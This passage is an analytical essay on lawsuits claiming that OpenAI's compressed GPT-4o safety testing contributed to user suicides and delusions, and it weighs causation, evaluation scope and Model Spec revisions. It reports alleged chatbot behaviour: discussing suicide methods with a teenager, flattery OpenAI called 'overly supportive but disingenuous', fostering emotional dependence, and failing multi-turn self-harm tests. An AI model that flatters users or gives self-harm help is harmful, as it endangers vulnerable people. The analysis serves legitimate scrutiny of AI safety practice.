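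Some of the Raines' claims go beyond the 2024 press accounts. They say, citing "reports", that a testing programme of several months was cut down to a week, but the press described only a final round of seven to nine days. Fortune's source said Murati refused more time, and the Raines give no source for their different account. They also cite William Saunders's remarks about rushed safety work, though he had left OpenAI three months before the launch.

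The testing week matters more to some of the Raines' claims than to others. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design however carefully it tested the product, so they could win that claim without mentioning the week. To prove negligence, they have to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company, which they say would have tested comprehensively before the launch. The week may help them most with punitive damages, for which they allege "conscious disregard" for users' safety, because knowingly cutting tests short looks worse than testing fully and missing something.

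Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four from the families of people who had died and three from surviving users. According to a Japanese summary of Ortutay's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (2025), an Associated Press report, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative. Allan Brooks, a surviving user, alleges in his *Amended Complaint* (2025) an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". If the plaintiffs can produce those warnings, they will have much better evidence than the press reports, because the staff complaints in those reports were about catastrophic risk.

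Newer suits repeat the claim in nearly identical words. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both allege that testing was compressed into a single week and that Altman overruled his safety team. Both also include the anonymous employee's remark about the launch party, but neither adds a new witness. The Raines had qualified the claim about the week with "according to reports", but the opening passages of the two later complaints present it as fact.

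### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

OpenAI answered the Raines in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before first using it.

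OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company also invoked Section 230, a US law that largely shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

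OpenAI's statement about mental health testing directly contradicts the Raines. How much it should count depends on which tests OpenAI ran, when it ran them, and whether they included long conversations.

In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases, including the Raines' and the seven from November, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused all the cases until a trial judge was assigned. The order did not decide whether any allegation was true.

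By 1 December 2026, the number of coordinated suits had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that four of the newer suits came in a single day in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible, so the plaintiffs' claims about the testing week remain allegations.

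### Would longer testing have found the problem?

To blame the harm on the short testing period, a plaintiff has to prove that OpenAI shortened its testing, that longer testing would have revealed the harmful behaviour, that OpenAI would then have changed the model or held it back, and that doing so would have prevented the harm to the user.

OpenAI's side conceded that the timing was "squeezed", which largely establishes the first step. The other three concern events that never happened. Even if each is 80% likely given the one before it, the chance that all three hold is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Courts don't multiply probabilities like this, and the Raines argue only that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in their son's death. But the calculation shows how much a single weak step would hurt their case.

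The hardest step to prove is that longer testing would have found the problem, because the disputed week was for the Preparedness evaluations, whose tracked categories cover catastrophic risks. Another month of hacking exercises would have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o responds to a distressed teenager. Persuasion is the closest category, but OpenAI's published persuasion tests measured political opinions, not flattery or emotional dependence.

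The plaintiffs' best reply comes from the GPT-4o system card. In it, OpenAI reported that some people in early testing used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared benign but needed further study over longer periods. It warned that people might come to need less human company, which could help the lonely but harm healthy relationships, and that a model that remembers personal details could make users too dependent on it.

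This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen emotional reliance. But OpenAI discussed the risk mainly in connection with the voice feature, which was not part of the May release, and didn't say whether it made these observations before 13 May. Forming a bond with a chatbot is also different from receiving dangerous replies during a crisis. OpenAI noticed the attachment during its testing, so the passage is better evidence that it knew of a risk than that it had too little time to find one.

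The Raines' more specific evidence on dangerous replies comes from test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 for its next major model, GPT-5, alongside scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with one-off prompts. They had already made this argument in the original complaint, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

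If the version launched in May 2024 had the same weakness, OpenAI could have found it quickly. A model that fails 26.5% of such conversations would fail at least one of ten about 95% of the time, assuming the conversations are independent:

1 − 0.735¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

Testers could run ten conversations in an afternoon. This helps the Raines show that OpenAI should have found the fault, but it weakens the argument that the short schedule kept OpenAI from finding it. A week was long enough for this test, so if OpenAI didn't run it, the more likely reason is that nobody had planned it.

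The phrase "almost entirely" may also be too strong. The outside red teamers held multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o, and self-harm was among their topics. But Adam used ChatGPT for about seven months, and a dependence that develops over months may not appear in any pre-launch test. A company could look for it by simulating long relationships or following volunteers over time, but would have to plan this well before the final week.

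### Would OpenAI have changed the model?

The Raines mainly allege that OpenAI chose the harmful behaviour on purpose to keep users engaged, which fits awkwardly with the argument about testing. In guidelines from 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In the first version of the Model Spec, published five days before the GPT-4o launch, it wrote that in conversations about mental health the model should offer support and crisis resources and "should not change or quit the conversation".

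If OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep talking, a test showing that it did would have counted as a success. The Raines themselves call the company's explanation that safeguards weaken in long conversations "a distraction" from the removal of the old rule. They can argue deliberate choice and inadequate testing in the alternative, as plaintiffs often do, but evidence that OpenAI acted deliberately makes it less likely that more testing would have changed anything.

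The old rule may also have been narrower than the plaintiffs claim. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the category they quote covers harmful content, and a person who admits to suicidal thoughts isn't necessarily asking for such content.

The Raines also suggest that haste could have caused harm regardless of the Preparedness evaluations. They allege that the early launch left OpenAI too little time to write a consistent Model Spec. The spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Careful reviewers might well have noticed that conflict. The Raines cite no witness or document showing that the launch date cut the work short, but internal drafts and emails could show whether it did.

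OpenAI has a mixed record of acting on the problems it finds. It delayed the voice feature for safety work, but it responded to early signs of user attachment by promising more research. Fixing the self-harm problem would have been far less disruptive than postponing the launch. The Raines point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal. If a test had clearly shown GPT-4o giving instructions for self-harm, the company would probably have tried to fix the problem, whatever it thought about keeping users engaged.

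Adam began using ChatGPT four months after the launch, so he would have used the same model even if OpenAI had tested it for another month and released it unchanged in June. The argument depends on the extra time leading to a different model.

### The launch version and later changes

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release, so some of the behaviour in these cases may not have existed when the testers examined it.

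| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | Adam Raine begins using ChatGPT regularly |
| January 2025 | By his parents' account, ChatGPT starts discussing suicide methods with him |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI revises the Model Spec and moves self-harm from "disallowed content" to topics that need extra care |
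| 11 April 2025 | Adam dies |
| 24 April 2025 | OpenAI begins releasing the flattering update that it soon withdrew |

The Raines blame both the original design and the February revision. They allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages mentioning self-harm increased tenfold. The May 2024 tests could not have examined the February revision, which OpenAI wrote nine months later. But the conversations about methods began before the revision, so on the parents' account it made an existing problem worse.

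They also assume that a new Model Spec changed ChatGPT's behaviour at once, but OpenAI would still have had to train or instruct a model to follow the new rules. Records of each update to GPT-4o would show whether and when OpenAI did this.

The April 2025 update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it 13 days after he died. The Raines nevertheless quote OpenAI's admission about the update, that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The update could matter more in other cases. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination wrote that their suits involved the same version of the product, but the name GPT-4o covers several versions, and each plaintiff may have to show which one was in use.

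### Safe use by hundreds of millions

In 2024, before Adam's death, OpenAI defended its persuasion rating partly by saying that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. The company was answering a question about catastrophic risk.

A few uneventful months are evidence against an obvious catastrophe, weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might manage later, and weaker still about harm to individuals. If 300 million people used a model and it seriously harmed one in a million (both figures are invented), 300 people would be harmed. Many of those cases would also stay hidden, because the conversations are private and relatives may never read them. The Raines discovered their son's chats only after his death.

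The Raines quote a September 2025 interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and then died. They treat this as acknowledging an epidemic, but even a full count of deaths among users wouldn't separate those that ChatGPT contributed to from those that would have happened anyway. If its replies raised or lowered the number by 5%, the difference would be about 75 deaths a week, and nobody could detect it from the total alone. Researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, or none.

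The lawsuits don't show that OpenAI's Preparedness ratings were wrong, because those ratings covered only catastrophic risk. A model could be correctly rated medium and still be dangerous to a teenager in crisis.
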